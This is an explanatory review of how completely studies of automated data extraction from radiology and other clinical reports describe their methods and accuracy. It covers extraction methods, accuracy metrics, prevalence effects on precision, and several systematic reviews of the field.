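# Reporting quality in studies of automated data extraction from radiology and clinical reports

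## Extracting data from radiology reports and measuring accuracy

Data extraction software turns a radiologist's written report on a scan into defined data fields, such as "pulmonary embolism: present". Researchers use these fields to find patients for studies and to label scans for training image-reading software, and hospitals use them to monitor the quality of care. The software uses natural language processing (NLP), with methods ranging from hand-written rules to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text. Developers usually publish an accuracy figure for their software. How much readers can rely on that figure depends partly on reporting quality, which is how completely the authors state what they did and found.

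### What a report contains and why it is hard to count

A radiology report is the official record of what a radiologist saw on a scan and concluded from it. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests that a report include details of the patient and examination, relevant clinical information, a body with the findings and any comparison with earlier scans, and an "impression" that gives the diagnosis or possible diagnoses. Most radiologists write free text within this outline. They write for the doctor who ordered the scan, who can understand synonyms, abbreviations and incomplete sentences that make word counts unreliable.

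Negation is the most obvious problem. In "No lesion observed", an example from *Toward Complete Structured Information Extraction from Radiology Reports Using Machine Learning*, software can correctly extract the word "lesion" without determining whether the patient has one. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* (Weng, Liu and Chen, 2023) examined 6,000 reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. Of 11,480 important diagnostic keywords, 39% appeared in statements that either denied the finding or mentioned it without linking it to an abnormality, such as a warning that the scan could not rule out a liver tumour.

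Radiologists also hedge, and McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, points out that some hedging is accurate because imaging findings are often not definitive. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, found hedges in 2,066 of 14,049 findings from 1,473 chest X-ray reports. The most common were "or", "likely" and "may".

Omitted findings are even harder to interpret. A radiologist may write "congestive heart failure" and leave out the enlarged heart that usually goes with it, as Rabaey and colleagues note. Professional guidance does not settle what an omission means. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* compared six guidelines and found that only three recommended reporting normal findings. An omission can therefore mean that the radiologist looked and found nothing, or that the finding did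 not seem worth mentioning.

### From a sentence to fields

A chest CT report might say, "No pleural effusion, possible pneumonia in the right lower lobe, and a 6 mm nodule in the left upper lobe, unchanged since March." A fairly detailed extraction from this invented sentence should yield the following.

| Finding | Status | Certainty | Site and size | Change since earlier scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
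| Pleural effusion | Absent | Definite | – | Not stated |
| Pneumonia | Present | Tentative | Right lower lobe | Not stated |
| Nodule | Present | Definite | Left upper lobe, 6 mm | Unchanged |
| Pneumothorax | Not mentioned | – | – | – |

Developers choose different fields to extract. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, gave each of 14 observations one of four values: present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. This scheme would record that the invented patient has a lung lesion, but not its size, its location or the reassuring fact that it has not grown. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) kept more of the sentence by marking each body part and observation and linking them with relations such as "located at" and "suggestive of".

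Some fields are much harder to extract than others. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs on German cancer reports at a Swiss hospital. The best model was 97.6% accurate on whether the report described metastases at a given site, and human coders were 98.4% accurate. On whether the cancer had responded to treatment, which requires judging change over time, the model was 78.3% accurate and the humans 86.0%. Accuracy on one field is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another, even with the same software and reports.

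Developers must also decide how to handle uncertain findings. They can keep them as a separate class, merge them into "present" or "absent", or drop them. Earlier studies of cancer outcomes generally merged or dropped them, according to *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis*. Dropping them removes many of the hardest cases from the test and probably inflates the measured accuracy. Readers can allow for this only if the study reports that uncertain findings were dropped.

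### Rules, classifiers, BERT and generative models

Rule-based software needs experts to write down in advance how radiologists phrase findings. The labeller that Irvin and colleagues built first searches the report's impression for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled by hand. It then checks each match against rules for uncertainty and negation, and treats a match that triggers no rule as positive. Finally, it combines the matches, so that one positive mention outweighs any number of uncertain or negative ones. The order of the checks matters because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would be labelled negative if the rule for "exclude" ran before the rule for "cannot exclude".

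Rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they fail on wording that their developers did not foresee. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *CheXbert* that one rule-based labeller marked a fracture as present in a report that gave "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture". Weng and colleagues describe how simple pattern-matching can also mistake "No change of tumor" for "No tumor", which would record a stable cancer as absent.

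Trained classifiers rely on reports that people have already labelled instead of rules. A statistical procedure finds the words and phrases associated with each label. *A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports* (Casey, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) covered 164 studies from 2015 to 2019, in which support vector machines and logistic regression were the most common classifiers of this older kind. Many of these systems used word counts and short phrases, which capture little of a sentence's structure.

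BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a language model that represents each word using the words on both sides of it. It is first trained on general text, and developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled reports. Radiologists' labels are expensive, so Smit and colleagues first trained their model on about 190,000 Stanford reports labelled by the rule-based labeller, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 labelled by radiologists. On 687 reports from a separate collection, it scored 0.798 on F1, a measure defined below, compared with 0.743 for the rules and 0.805 for a radiologist. Even before training on the radiologists' labels, the model recognised misspellings such as "cariomegaly" that the rules missed.

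Generative LLMs such as GPT-4 or Llama need only a prompt, which is the instruction and text a user gives the model. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) gave 22 LLMs a definition of each field and a list of permitted answers, then ran them on 2,923 German CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The two best models reached an F1 of 0.98, and a rule-based extractor reached 0.81. The reports came from a fixed template that radiologists could edit afterwards, and the rules failed when the edited wording no longer matched exactly. Sending only those failures to an LLM raised F1 to 0.99 and cut LLM calls by 86%.

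LLMs reduce the need for labelled data, but developers still need labelled reports to test the model and often to write the prompt. Passweg and colleagues, for example, refined their prompt by trial and error on 100 reports. Prompt wording can change the answers, as can settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words.

### The labels and the test

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing the software's output with a reference standard, the labels that count as correct. Human readers usually assign these labels. In the study by Irvin and colleagues, two radiologists independently labelled 1,000 reports and settled disagreements by discussion. Weng and colleagues relied on a single radiologist, who was also an author. Studies with two or more readers can report annotator agreement, often as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

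These labels normally describe the report, not the patient. If the radiologist overlooked a clot, software that records "no embolism" has extracted the report correctly. Fink and colleagues say this explicitly. Their reference standard is unusual because it came partly from the rule-based extractor itself. Two radiologists reviewed the 769 fields, out of 40,922, that the extractor had flagged as invalid, and the rest kept the extractor's values. A check of 400 accepted fields found no extractor errors. Treating the extractor's accepted answers as true should favour the rules, but the best LLMs still comfortably outperformed them.

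*Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) observes that other researchers have used rule-generated labels as the entire reference standard because human labels are scarce. A model tested this way is scored as correct when it reproduces the rules' mistakes.

Developers normally divide their reports into a training set, from which the software learns; a validation set, on which they compare versions and adjust settings; and a test set, which they reserve for the final score. For an LLM, the reports used to refine the prompt serve as the validation set. Passweg and colleagues tested on 300 reports, separate from the 100 they had used for prompts. If developers tune on the test reports, the score partly measures how well the software was fitted to those particular reports. This is one form of test-data leakage, in which test reports, or knowledge of them, reach the model or its developers before the test.

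"Validation" has a second meaning in clinical research, where validating a tool means testing the finished product. Weng and colleagues use both senses in one paper. They call their study an "internal validation" in the subtitle, and describe training, validation and test data in the methods. If a team reports only that it "validated the model on 500 reports", readers can't tell whether this was a fair final test or the tuning that came before it.

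External validation means testing on reports from an institution that played no part in development. Casey and colleagues used a looser definition that also included testing on a different type of scan or patient population. Jain and colleagues' results show why external validation is useful but needs careful interpretation. They trained a model on reports from a Boston hospital and tested how well it linked findings to each other and to body parts. It scored 0.82 on 50 other reports from that hospital and 0.73 on 50 from Stanford. The radiologist benchmark fell further, from 0.95 to 0.75, so much of the model's drop may reflect less consistent labels on the Stanford reports.

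### The accuracy measures

Suppose software searches 1,000 reports for one finding, which 50 of them contain. It correctly flags 45 of the 50 (true positives, TP) and misses 5 (false negatives, FN). Of the other 950 reports, it wrongly flags 19 (false positives, FP) and correctly leaves 931 unflagged (true negatives, TN).

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of true cases that the software finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 45/50 = 90% |
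| Specificity | Share of true negatives correctly left negative | TN / (TN + FP) | 931/950 = 98% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of positive results that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 45/64 = 70% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 90/114 = 0.79 |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | (TP + TN) / all reports | 976/1,000 = 97.6% |

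All five results describe the same performance. The accuracy looks excellent because 931 of the 976 correct answers are negatives, most of them presumably easy. Software that answered "absent" every time would be 95% accurate but miss every positive case. F1 leaves out true negatives, so they can't inflate it, but it doesn't show whether the errors are misses or false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common the finding is:

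precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence here is the share of reports that contain the finding. With recall fixed at 90% and specificity at 98%, the same software gives very different results in settings with different prevalence.

| Reports with the finding, per 1,000 | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
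| 200 | 180 | 16 | 92% | 0.91 | 96.4% |
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 70% | 0.79 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% | 0.46 | 97.9% |

As the finding becomes rarer, accuracy rises slightly, but the share of positive results that are wrong rises to more than two thirds. Precision therefore depends heavily on the composition of the test set. Developers who gather test reports by keyword search, as Weng and colleagues did, will usually have a higher proportion of positive cases than a hospital's ordinary stream of reports, so their tests will tend to overestimate precision in everyday use.

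The same effect appears in real data from the Swiss cancer reports. The test set held 193 positive and 2,441 negative items on metastases, so always answering "absent" would have been about 93% accurate. Llama 3.3 scored 95.7%, but its precision was only 64.6%, so roughly one in three of the metastases it recorded was false. The best model, gpt-oss:120b, was less than two percentage points more accurate, but its precision was much higher, at 90.6%.

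Studies that cover several findings must also average their results, either by pooling all the items (a micro-average) or by giving each finding equal weight (a macro-average). The rule-based labeller of Irvin and colleagues recognised uncertain findings with a micro-average F1 of 0.848 and a macro-average F1 of 0.770. Its F1 for uncertain lung opacity was only 0.286, which a reader could not tell from either average.

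### Reporting quality and risk of bias

Reporting quality is separate from risk of bias, which is the chance that a study's design or conduct distorted its result. For example, a team might draw 600 reports at random from three hospitals, have two radiologists label each one independently, and fix the prompt before anyone opens the test reports. If the published paper gives little more than the model's name and "accuracy 96%", readers cannot tell this sound study from a careless one.

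Suppose a team picks 80 clearly worded reports, and one author labels them after seeing the software's answers. The team then rewrites the prompt until the score on those same 80 reports stops rising. If the paper describes every step, its reporting is excellent, but an attentive reader can work out that its accuracy figure is close to worthless.

Passweg and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for LLM studies, and they acknowledge that their reference standard favoured the human coders because it was based on those coders' agreed answers. Two senior oncologists reviewed the best model's disagreements with the labels without knowing the source of each answer. They did not confirm the original label in 16 of 64 cases on metastases and 14 of 64 on treatment response. With the revised labels, the model came within the study's preset margin of human accuracy on treatment response,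 a test it had previously failed. Because the oncologists reviewed only disagreements, their revisions could raise the model's score but not lower it. Readers can weigh both biases because Passweg and colleagues disclosed how they set and revised the labels. A study can earn credit for that disclosure on a checklist, such as the 15 reporting criteria that reviewers applied to earlier radiology studies, but the checklist score doesn't measure how far either bias moved the result.

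## Reviews of radiology studies before generative models

Those 15 criteria come from *The reporting quality of natural language processing studies* (Davidson, Poon and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 164 studies of software that reads radiology reports. The studies appeared between January 2015 and October 2019, when developers still relied on rules, trained classifiers and early neural networks. The median study met five of the 15 criteria.

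Davidson and colleagues were updating *Natural language processing in radiology*, a 2016 review by Pons, Braun and colleagues. *A scoping review of natural language processing of radiology reports* (Saha, Burns and Kulkarni, 2023) calls it the first known systematic review of the field. Pons and colleagues found 67 publications up to October 2014 and described what each system extracted, how it worked and how well it performed, but they did not assess reporting quality. *Natural language processing may automate data extraction from radiologic reports*, a summary by physicians at 2 Minute Medicine, gives ranges of 91% to 99% for sensitivity and 53% to 86% for positive predictive value, which means that nearly half of the positive results were false at the low end. Only 20 of the 67 studies described a system in operational use.

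Pons and colleagues suggested several reasons why so few systems reached the clinic: nobody had settled how accurate the software needed to be, clinicians wanted decisions they could inspect and justify, and human accuracy on the same task was often unknown. Casey and colleagues, who wrote a companion review of the same 164 studies, saw little evidence that anyone had solved these problems by 2019. Reporting annotator agreement would help with the last problem by giving readers a rough benchmark for human accuracy.

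### How the reviewers found and scored the studies

Davidson and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 27 November 2019 for papers that combined radiology with terms such as "natural language" or "text mining". They also followed citations to and from the review by Pons and colleagues. An automated filter removed 4,402 of the 4,836 records found, including patents, papers in other languages and papers with "review" in the title. Four people then screened the remaining titles and abstracts by hand, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.70, and eight read the full papers.

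The citation search found 84 of the 164 studies the team included. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an automated search of Google Scholar may have missed others.

No reporting guideline or risk-of-bias tool existed for clinical NLP, so Davidson and colleagues devised their own criteria. They drew on guidance for epidemiology and early guidance for medical AI, and agreed as a group on items general enough to fit both hand-written rules and neural networks. The table lists all 15 criteria. Its counts for dataset size and for the training, test and validation sets are calculated from percentages, because the paper reported those results only as percentages.

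| Area | Criterion | Studies meeting it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | How the reports were sampled | 71 of 164 | 43.3% |
| Data source | Whether scans came from one machine or comparable machines | 11 of 164 | 6.7% |
| Datasets | Dataset larger than 200 | 140 of 164 | 85.4% |
| Datasets | Size of training set | 104 of 164 | 63.4% |
| Datasets | Size of test set | 111 of 164 | 67.7% |
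| Datasets | Size of validation set | 75 of 164 | 45.7% |
| Reference standard | Size of annotated dataset | 110 of 164 | 67.1% |
| Reference standard | Annotation by a radiologist or specialist clinician | 70 of 164 | 42.7% |
| Reference standard | Number of annotators | 91 of 164 | 55.5% |
| Reference standard | Annotator agreement | 67 of 110 | 60.9% |
| Outcomes | Precision | 80 of 164 | 48.8% |
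| Outcomes | Recall | 88 of 164 | 53.7% |
| Reproducibility | External validation | 15 of 139 | 10.8% |
| Reproducibility | Data available | 14 of 164 | 8.5% |
| Reproducibility | Code available | 15 of 164 | 9.1% |

These counts average about 6.5 criteria per study, more than the median of five. If the team scored individual studies by the same rules, the better-reported half must have averaged about eight. A minority of thorough papers therefore raised the average, which overstates how well the typical paper was reported.

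Davidson and colleagues call reporting poor where fewer than half of the studies met a criterion, which was true of eight of the 15 criteria. Annotator agreement is not among the eight because 67 of 110 studies (60.9%) reported it. However, those 110 are only the studies that gave the size of their annotated dataset, which leaves out any that used human labels but didn't say how many. Out of all 164 studies, 67 is only 40.9%. That figure is too low, since a few of the studies built vocabularies and may have had no labels to compare. Among studies that should have reported agreement, the share that did so probably lies between the two figures.

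The denominator for external validation excludes 25 studies, presumably because the question did not apply to them. This exclusion matters less here, because the share is about 9% even with those studies included.

The sampling result bears most directly on published accuracy. Of the 71 studies that explained how they chose their reports, 33 used consecutive reports, which should resemble a hospital's usual mix, and 38 used some other method. The remaining 93 studies did not explain their sampling, so readers cannot tell whether the test sets had an unusually high share of positive cases, and therefore whether the reported precision would hold in everyday use.

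### What the criteria mix and miss

Several criteria assess how researchers did a study rather than how well they reported it. Dataset size was given in 153 papers, but only 140 met the criterion, because the others did not pass the threshold of 200. A team that tests its software on 150 reports and says so would fail because its sample is small, even though it reported the size properly.

The threshold is also a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough. Suppose a test set has 200 reports, 20 of which mention a blood clot, and the software finds 18 of those 20. Its recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The interval is wide because only 20 reports are positive, and adding 10,000 unlabelled reports to the dataset would not narrow it.

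The criterion on expert annotation has a similar flaw. Annotators' expertise was described in 78 studies (47.6%), but only the 70 that confirmed a radiologist or specialist clinician had done the work received credit, so the other eight got none for their reporting. The three reproducibility criteria are defined as whether authors reported external validation, data availability and code availability, yet the counts appear to include only studies that had validated or shared something. If so, a hospital team that explained why privacy rules prevented it from sharing patients' reports would score the same as one that never mentioned data availability.

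The scanner criterion seems to belong to research on images. Extraction software processes the radiologist's text, so the make of the scanner can affect the software's output only through what the radiologist saw and wrote. But the criterion counts as much as annotator agreement in the total score.

"Validation" is ambiguous here too, because it can mean either tuning or a final test. Davidson and colleagues define the validation set as a separate dataset, from inside or outside the original data, for evaluating software "in a clinical setting". The 75 studies that met this criterion may therefore include some that reported a final test and others that reported tuning.

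The list's larger gaps are in its outcome criteria, which cover precision and recall but not specificity, the number of positive cases, confidence intervals, analysis of the software's errors or how researchers handled uncertain findings. A paper can therefore meet both criteria without giving a hospital enough information to predict how the software would perform there.

Two studies could both report a precision of 70% and a recall of 90% but differ in specificity. If 5% of the test reports in the first study contained the finding, its specificity would be about 98%. If 20% contained it in the second, specificity would be only about 90%. At a hospital where 1% of reports contain the finding, precision would be about 31% for the first system and 9% for the second, assuming recall and specificity stayed the same.

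| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Published precision and recall | 70%, 90% | 70%, 90% |
| Positive reports in the test set | 5% | 20% |
| Implied specificity | 98.0% | 90.4% |
| Expected precision at the hospital | 31% | 9% |

Readers cannot tell these two systems apart without the second or third row. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need further outcome measures and that machine learning studies should report more about their settings. They left out items specific to one method because they wanted a single list for the whole field.

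### Two counts of the same papers

Casey and colleagues shared most of their team with Davidson and colleagues. Both groups extracted data from the same 164 papers, but their counts differ.

| Item reported | Davidson and colleagues | Casey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training set | 104 | 129 |
| Size of test set | 111 | 81 |
| Size of annotated dataset | 110 | 97 |
| Annotator agreement | 67 | 56 |
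| External validation | 15 | 10 |
| Data available | 14 | 14 |
| Code available | 15 | 15 |

The gap on external validation is particularly odd because Casey and colleagues found fewer studies than Davidson and colleagues, despite using the looser definition.

Casey and colleagues acknowledge that some of their data were subjective and hard to agree on. Vague wording in the papers they reviewed probably contributed to this. If authors write that they "evaluated the system on 300 held-out reports from the validation cohort", two careful reviewers can reasonably classify the 300 reports differently. The two teams agree exactly on data and code availability, which a reviewer can check by looking for a link or a statement.

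The percentages for data splits and annotation are therefore less exact than their decimal places suggest, and a difference of ten points between two criteria may mean little. The finding on external validation still holds, because the share is about a tenth or less by either count.

### Whether reporting improved

Davidson and colleagues saw no apparent improvement between 2015 and 2019 in a chart of yearly percentages, but they note in their discussion that the percentages for three items rose. The numbers of studies in this table are calculated from their percentages.

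| Size reported | 2015 (22 studies) | 2019 (55 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 10 (45.5%) | 41 (74.5%) |
| Test set | 9 (40.9%) | 43 (78.2%) |
| Validation set | 7 (31.8%) | 31 (56.4%) |

These are large changes. A simple comparison of the two years gives p-values of about 0.002 for the test set, 0.015 for the training set and a borderline 0.05 for the validation set. These values somewhat overstate the evidence, because the three items were singled out for having risen, and a fair test would account for the other 12.

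Part of the rise may also come from a change in methods. No study in 2015 relied on deep learning alone, and 14 did in 2019. Deep learning needs a training set, whereas someone who writes rules by hand may never define one, so the share of papers that give a training set size could grow without anyone becoming more careful. Reporting of test set size rose the most, and the change in methods explains this rise less well because every kind of software needs a test set, so this reporting probably did improve.

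Davidson and colleagues found no clear improvement in the reporting of key data that would let others reproduce the work. Each of the three reproducibility criteria was met by only 14 or 15 studies in the whole period. By 2019, readers were more likely to learn how many reports a team had tested its software on, but they could seldom run the software themselves.

### Data sizes and comparability

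Even papers that gave their data sizes were hard to compare, because some authors counted reports and others counted sentences or patients. Casey and colleagues could compare the number of reports used in 135 of the 164 studies. Of these, 53 used more than 10,000 reports and 15 used fewer than 500. The median was 8,000 reports for studies that used only rules and 918 for those that combined several methods.

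The labelled part was usually much smaller than the full dataset. Casey and colleagues found 45 studies that described human annotation of whole reports and gave the number of annotators, their agreement or both. In 42 of these, people had labelled fewer than 3,000 reports, and in 15 they had labelled fewer than 500. The accuracy figure in a paper on tens of thousands of reports may therefore be based on only a few hundred.

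Among studies that reported kappa for annotator agreement, values ranged from 0.43 to 1, which is perfect agreement. At 0.43, annotators often disagreed about what a report said, so a high software score against their labels is difficult to interpret. Some studies reported percentage agreement or precision instead of kappa. Many studies used different metrics for human agreement and software performance, so readers could not compare the two.

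Performance measures varied as well. Some authors reported a single figure, such as accuracy or F1, and Casey and colleagues suspect that these figures are each team's best result. In 17% of the studies F1 was above 0.85, but most teams had used their own hospital's data. Few of the teams that compared several methods tested whether the differences were statistically significant. Average F1 looked higher for studies that used only rules or only deep learning, and lower for software that monitored patients or diseases. Casey and colleagues offer these averages as a broad overview and sensibly warn against using them to rank methods, because a team with an easy task could score higher than one with better software.

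They recommend that authors describe their data source and how they split the data, the annotators and their expertise, and several performance measures. They also ask for significance tests, shared code and common datasets for comparing systems. Common datasets are needed because even perfectly reported studies can't show which software is better if they use different reports and extract different findings.

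### Reporting quality and measured performance

Davidson and colleagues also looked for a link between reporting quality and performance. They divided the studies into a high group, which met more than five criteria, and a low group, which met five or fewer, then plotted precision, recall and F1 for each. They saw no clear pattern.

The analysis cannot show that poorly reported studies are as trustworthy as the rest, mainly because the plots contain only published scores. Suppose two teams each publish an F1 of 0.90, but one tested its software on fresh reports and the other kept adjusting its software on the test reports until the score rose from 0.80. The plots would show the same score for both, even though the second team's software would do worse on new reports. To detect inflated scores, someone would have to run both systems on data that neither team had seen. This was rarely possible,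 because code was available for only 15 studies.

Two real effects could also have cancelled each other out. Skilled teams may both write better papers and build better software, which would raise the scores in the high group. Careful teams may choose harder tests, such as reports from another hospital, which would lower those scores.

The method could easily have hidden a link. Davidson and colleagues attribute its absence to the variety of the studies, whose tasks ranged from finding fractures to correcting spelling. Differences in difficulty between tasks could hide any effect of reporting. The median split also discards information, because it groups papers that met six criteria with those that met 14 but separates them from papers that met five. The team judged the result by eye and did not estimate how large a link their data could rule out.

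The comparison also has a selection problem, because the plots could include only studies that gave at least one of the three scores. The worst-reported papers, which gave no usable score, were missing. Precision and recall were also two of the 15 criteria, so a study that gave both already had two of the six points it needed for the high group. This made the groups unequal before they were compared.

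Given this result, readers can't take a high F1 score as a sign of good reporting, or a long methods section as a sign of accurate software.

### BERT and its predecessors

Only one of the 164 studies used BERT to represent words. A 2022 review by Linna and Kahn, summarised in *Revolutionizing Radiology with Natural Language Processing and Chatbot Technologies* (Lastrucci, Wandael and colleagues, 2024), described a shift towards deep learning and transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT. Linna and Kahn searched three databases for papers from January 2016 to 21 April 2021 and found 228 studies. The increase from 67 to 164 to 228 studies across the reviews shows that the field was active, but it is a poor measure of how fast the field grew, because the reviews covered different periods and used different search methods.

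*Bidirectional encoder representations from transformers in radiology* (Gorenstein, Konen and colleagues, 2024) covers 30 studies of BERT-type models up to February 2023. All were retrospective, meaning the researchers used existing records and did not follow the software in live use.

Reichenpfader, Müller and Denecke (2024) give the most useful account of reporting in this period in *A scoping review of large language model based approaches for information extraction*. They searched five databases on 1 August 2023 and included 34 studies. They defined a large language model broadly, as any deep learning model with more than a million parameters that had learned from unlabelled text. Of the 34 studies, 28 used transformers, nearly all of them BERT-type, and six used an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. None used a generative model.

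External validation was still uncommon. Reichenpfader and colleagues count seven studies with external validation in their results section and six in their discussion. They give F1 scores on both internal and external data for five studies, and in all five the score was lower on the external data.

| Task | Items extracted | Internal F1 | External F1 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical terms in Japanese reports | 7 | 95.36 | 94.62 | 0.74 |
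| Brain injuries on CT | 64 | 96.00 | 92.84 | 3.16 |
| Personal details in Spanish reports | 7 | 97.72 | 92.63 | 5.09 |
| Malignancy score for thyroid nodules | 1 | 98.00 | 85.00 | 13.00 |
| Lung cancer concepts | 3 | 74.00 | 39.00 | 35.00 |

Internal scores did not predict external scores well. The thyroid software had the highest internal F1 of the five but scored 13 points lower externally, while the software for Japanese reports started lower and hardly changed. The number of items extracted does not explain the differences either, since the system that extracted 64 items lost about three points and the one that extracted three lost 35.

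Five studies are too few to estimate how much scores typically fall at a new hospital. Reichenpfader and colleagues also recorded the best model's score and, where a study compared several datasets, the highest result. Choosing the best internal score can exaggerate the drop. Some of the drop may also come from the labels at the second hospital, as in the test by Jain and colleagues, where the radiologist benchmark fell along with the model's score. Even so, scores fell in all five studies, which gives readers good reason to expect a lower score at a new hospital.

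Reporting was better on some points than in the older studies. Authors gave at least some of the model's training settings in 28 of the 34 papers, and ten teams (29%) said their code was available, compared with 9% in the earlier review. The selection of papers may partly explain the difference, because Reichenpfader and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed work and excluded studies that simply sorted whole reports into two classes.

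Information about the labels remained patchy. Researchers reported measuring annotator agreement in 23 studies but gave the result in only 16. In 23 of the 34 papers, authors did not mention any written guidelines for annotators, so readers could not tell, for example, whether "possible pneumonia" counted as pneumonia. Authors stated in only five papers that two people had labelled each report independently. Later reviewers had the same difficulty. *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information*, a 2025 meta-analysis, rated the risk of bias in the reference standard as unclear in 20 of its 28 studies.

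Of the 34 papers, 11 gave some breakdown of how often each item occurred in the data, and only seven gave a detailed one. Readers need this information to adjust precision for another hospital, as in the worked example above. Some papers used "test set" and "validation set" interchangeably. Others left it unclear whether the stated size of a dataset included unlabelled reports.

None of the papers explicitly stated the language of the reports, so Reichenpfader and colleagues inferred it from the corresponding author's address. This method can mislead, since one team with an address in the Netherlands had used reports from an Indian hospital. Another team said its data were available online, but the repository it cited contained no data.

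Reichenpfader and colleagues conclude that they cannot compare the F1 scores, which ranged from 69 to 98 across the studies that gave an average. Researchers had extracted between one and 75 items, from different reports, and had averaged their results in several ways. Some counted an answer as correct only if it matched the label exactly, while others accepted a partial match. The reviewers ask researchers to publish the formula for each measure and a score for every class alongside the average. One reviewer extracted most of the review's own data alone, after a trial on two studies.

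The review found no generative models partly because ChatGPT had been public for only eight months at the time of the search. Data protection rules also restricted the use of commercial models on patients' reports, and the best open models needed more computing power than most hospitals had. The review excluded preprints, where early work tends to appear. Reichenpfader and colleagues looked briefly at papers published after their search and saw little benefit from the new models. In one comparison, ChatGPT had an average F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a BERT-based system and 0.93 for hand-written rules.

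That comparison used an early version of ChatGPT without worked examples in the prompt, and it is already out of date. In the 2026 tests by Fink and colleagues, the best LLMs easily outperformed the rules. Generative models also changed what authors need to disclose. A team that only prompts a model has no training set to describe, but its results can depend on the prompt, the model version and the temperature, none of which is among the 15 criteria. Extraction has since become the most common topic in studies of LLMs for radiology reporting, accounting for 28 of the 93 such papers in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026).

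## Reviews of studies on other clinical text

Davidson and colleagues reviewed only radiology studies, so they did not establish whether studies of other clinical text are reported better. Reviews published since 2025 suggest that on the whole they are not. Teams that work with pathology reports, surgical notes and general clinical notes share their code more often than the older radiology teams did, but they seem no more likely to report annotator agreement or to test their software at another hospital.

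### Clinical registries

A clinical registry records the same facts about every patient with a particular disease or treatment. Many of those facts are in free text, and staff usually copy them into the registry by hand. *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text* (Liu, Blake and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that automated this work. The reviewers searched five databases for papers from January 2000 to 3 June 2025 and screened 5,673 records, but only 15 studies qualified. Six used pathology reports and four used surgical notes. The only study of generative LLMs had a test set of 25 reports.

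Liu and colleagues rated risk of bias with 12 questions adapted from PROBAST, a tool for assessing studies of prediction models. The questions cover data, modelling, outcome and reproducibility. Six studies had a low risk overall. Nearly half had a high risk in the data domain because they did not properly describe either the sampling or the reference standard. The reproducibility domain covers whether data, code and models are available, which is separate from bias.

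Seven of the 15 teams shared their code, two released their rules or trained models, and one shared its data. The shared data were COVID-19 case reports from the US National Library of Medicine, so no team released a hospital's own records.

Four of the 15 studies had external validation by the reviewers' definition, which included testing on records from a different period. Two of those four tested only on records from a different period at a single hospital, so at most two of the 15 tested their software on another institution's text.

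Five teams said their software was filling a real registry. This is about the same share as the 20 of 67 radiology systems that Pons and colleagues found in operational use. Liu and colleagues list no performance figure for one of the five systems, the one for a Canadian registry of kidney diseases.

The studies gave little information about their labels. People labelled the text in 12 studies, and eight of these gave the number of annotators. Two used a single annotator, and only three of the other ten reported agreement between annotators, with kappas of 0.75, 0.84 and 0.96.

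### Cancer records and selective reporting

*Large Language Model Applications for Health Information Extraction in Oncology* (Chen, Alnassar and colleagues, 2025) searched one database on 2 June 2024 and included 24 papers. It counted BERT-type models as LLMs, and 18 of the papers used them, while the other six used ChatGPT. At least seven of the papers have titles that mention radiology, CT or ultrasound reports, so the review is an imperfect comparison with radiology.

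Chen and colleagues rated 15 papers at moderate risk of bias and nine at low risk. They rated 21 papers at moderate risk of selective reporting and 21 at moderate risk of confounding. They used ROBINS-I, a tool for non-randomised studies of treatments, where confounding can arise if sicker patients tend to receive one of the treatments. This has no obvious equivalent when software reads a fixed set of reports.

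The ratings are also questionable. Under ROBINS-I, a paper normally gets a low overall rating only if every domain is rated low, so at most three papers should have qualified, not nine. The two raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.43) before resolving their differences by discussion.

Selective reporting, in which researchers see several results and publish the ones they prefer, is still a concern in this field. Extraction studies offer many opportunities for it because a team can test several models and prompts on dozens of fields and score each with several measures.

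Some studies that reported all their results show how much the choice of which results to report can matter. In one study of kidney surgery notes, GPT-4 was 91% accurate on the surgical approach but only 31% accurate on how long the surgeon had cut off the kidney's blood supply. Greß, Otto and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automated Data Extraction and Secondary Use*, attribute the gap to the varied wording of the second field. Software for a spine surgery registry, one of the 15 in the review by Liu and colleagues, had an accuracy of 98.9% but a recall of 72.3%. Reporting only the accuracy would have hidden that the software missed more than a quarter of the positive cases.

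Results also depend on the choice of test reports. Shankar, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer*, describe a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.0% on synthetic test cases and 87.7% on real pathology reports. The two scores don't measure quite the same thing, because the real reports had no negative labels and so could not be used to detect false alarms. Even so, the synthetic result alone would have led hospitals to expect too much.

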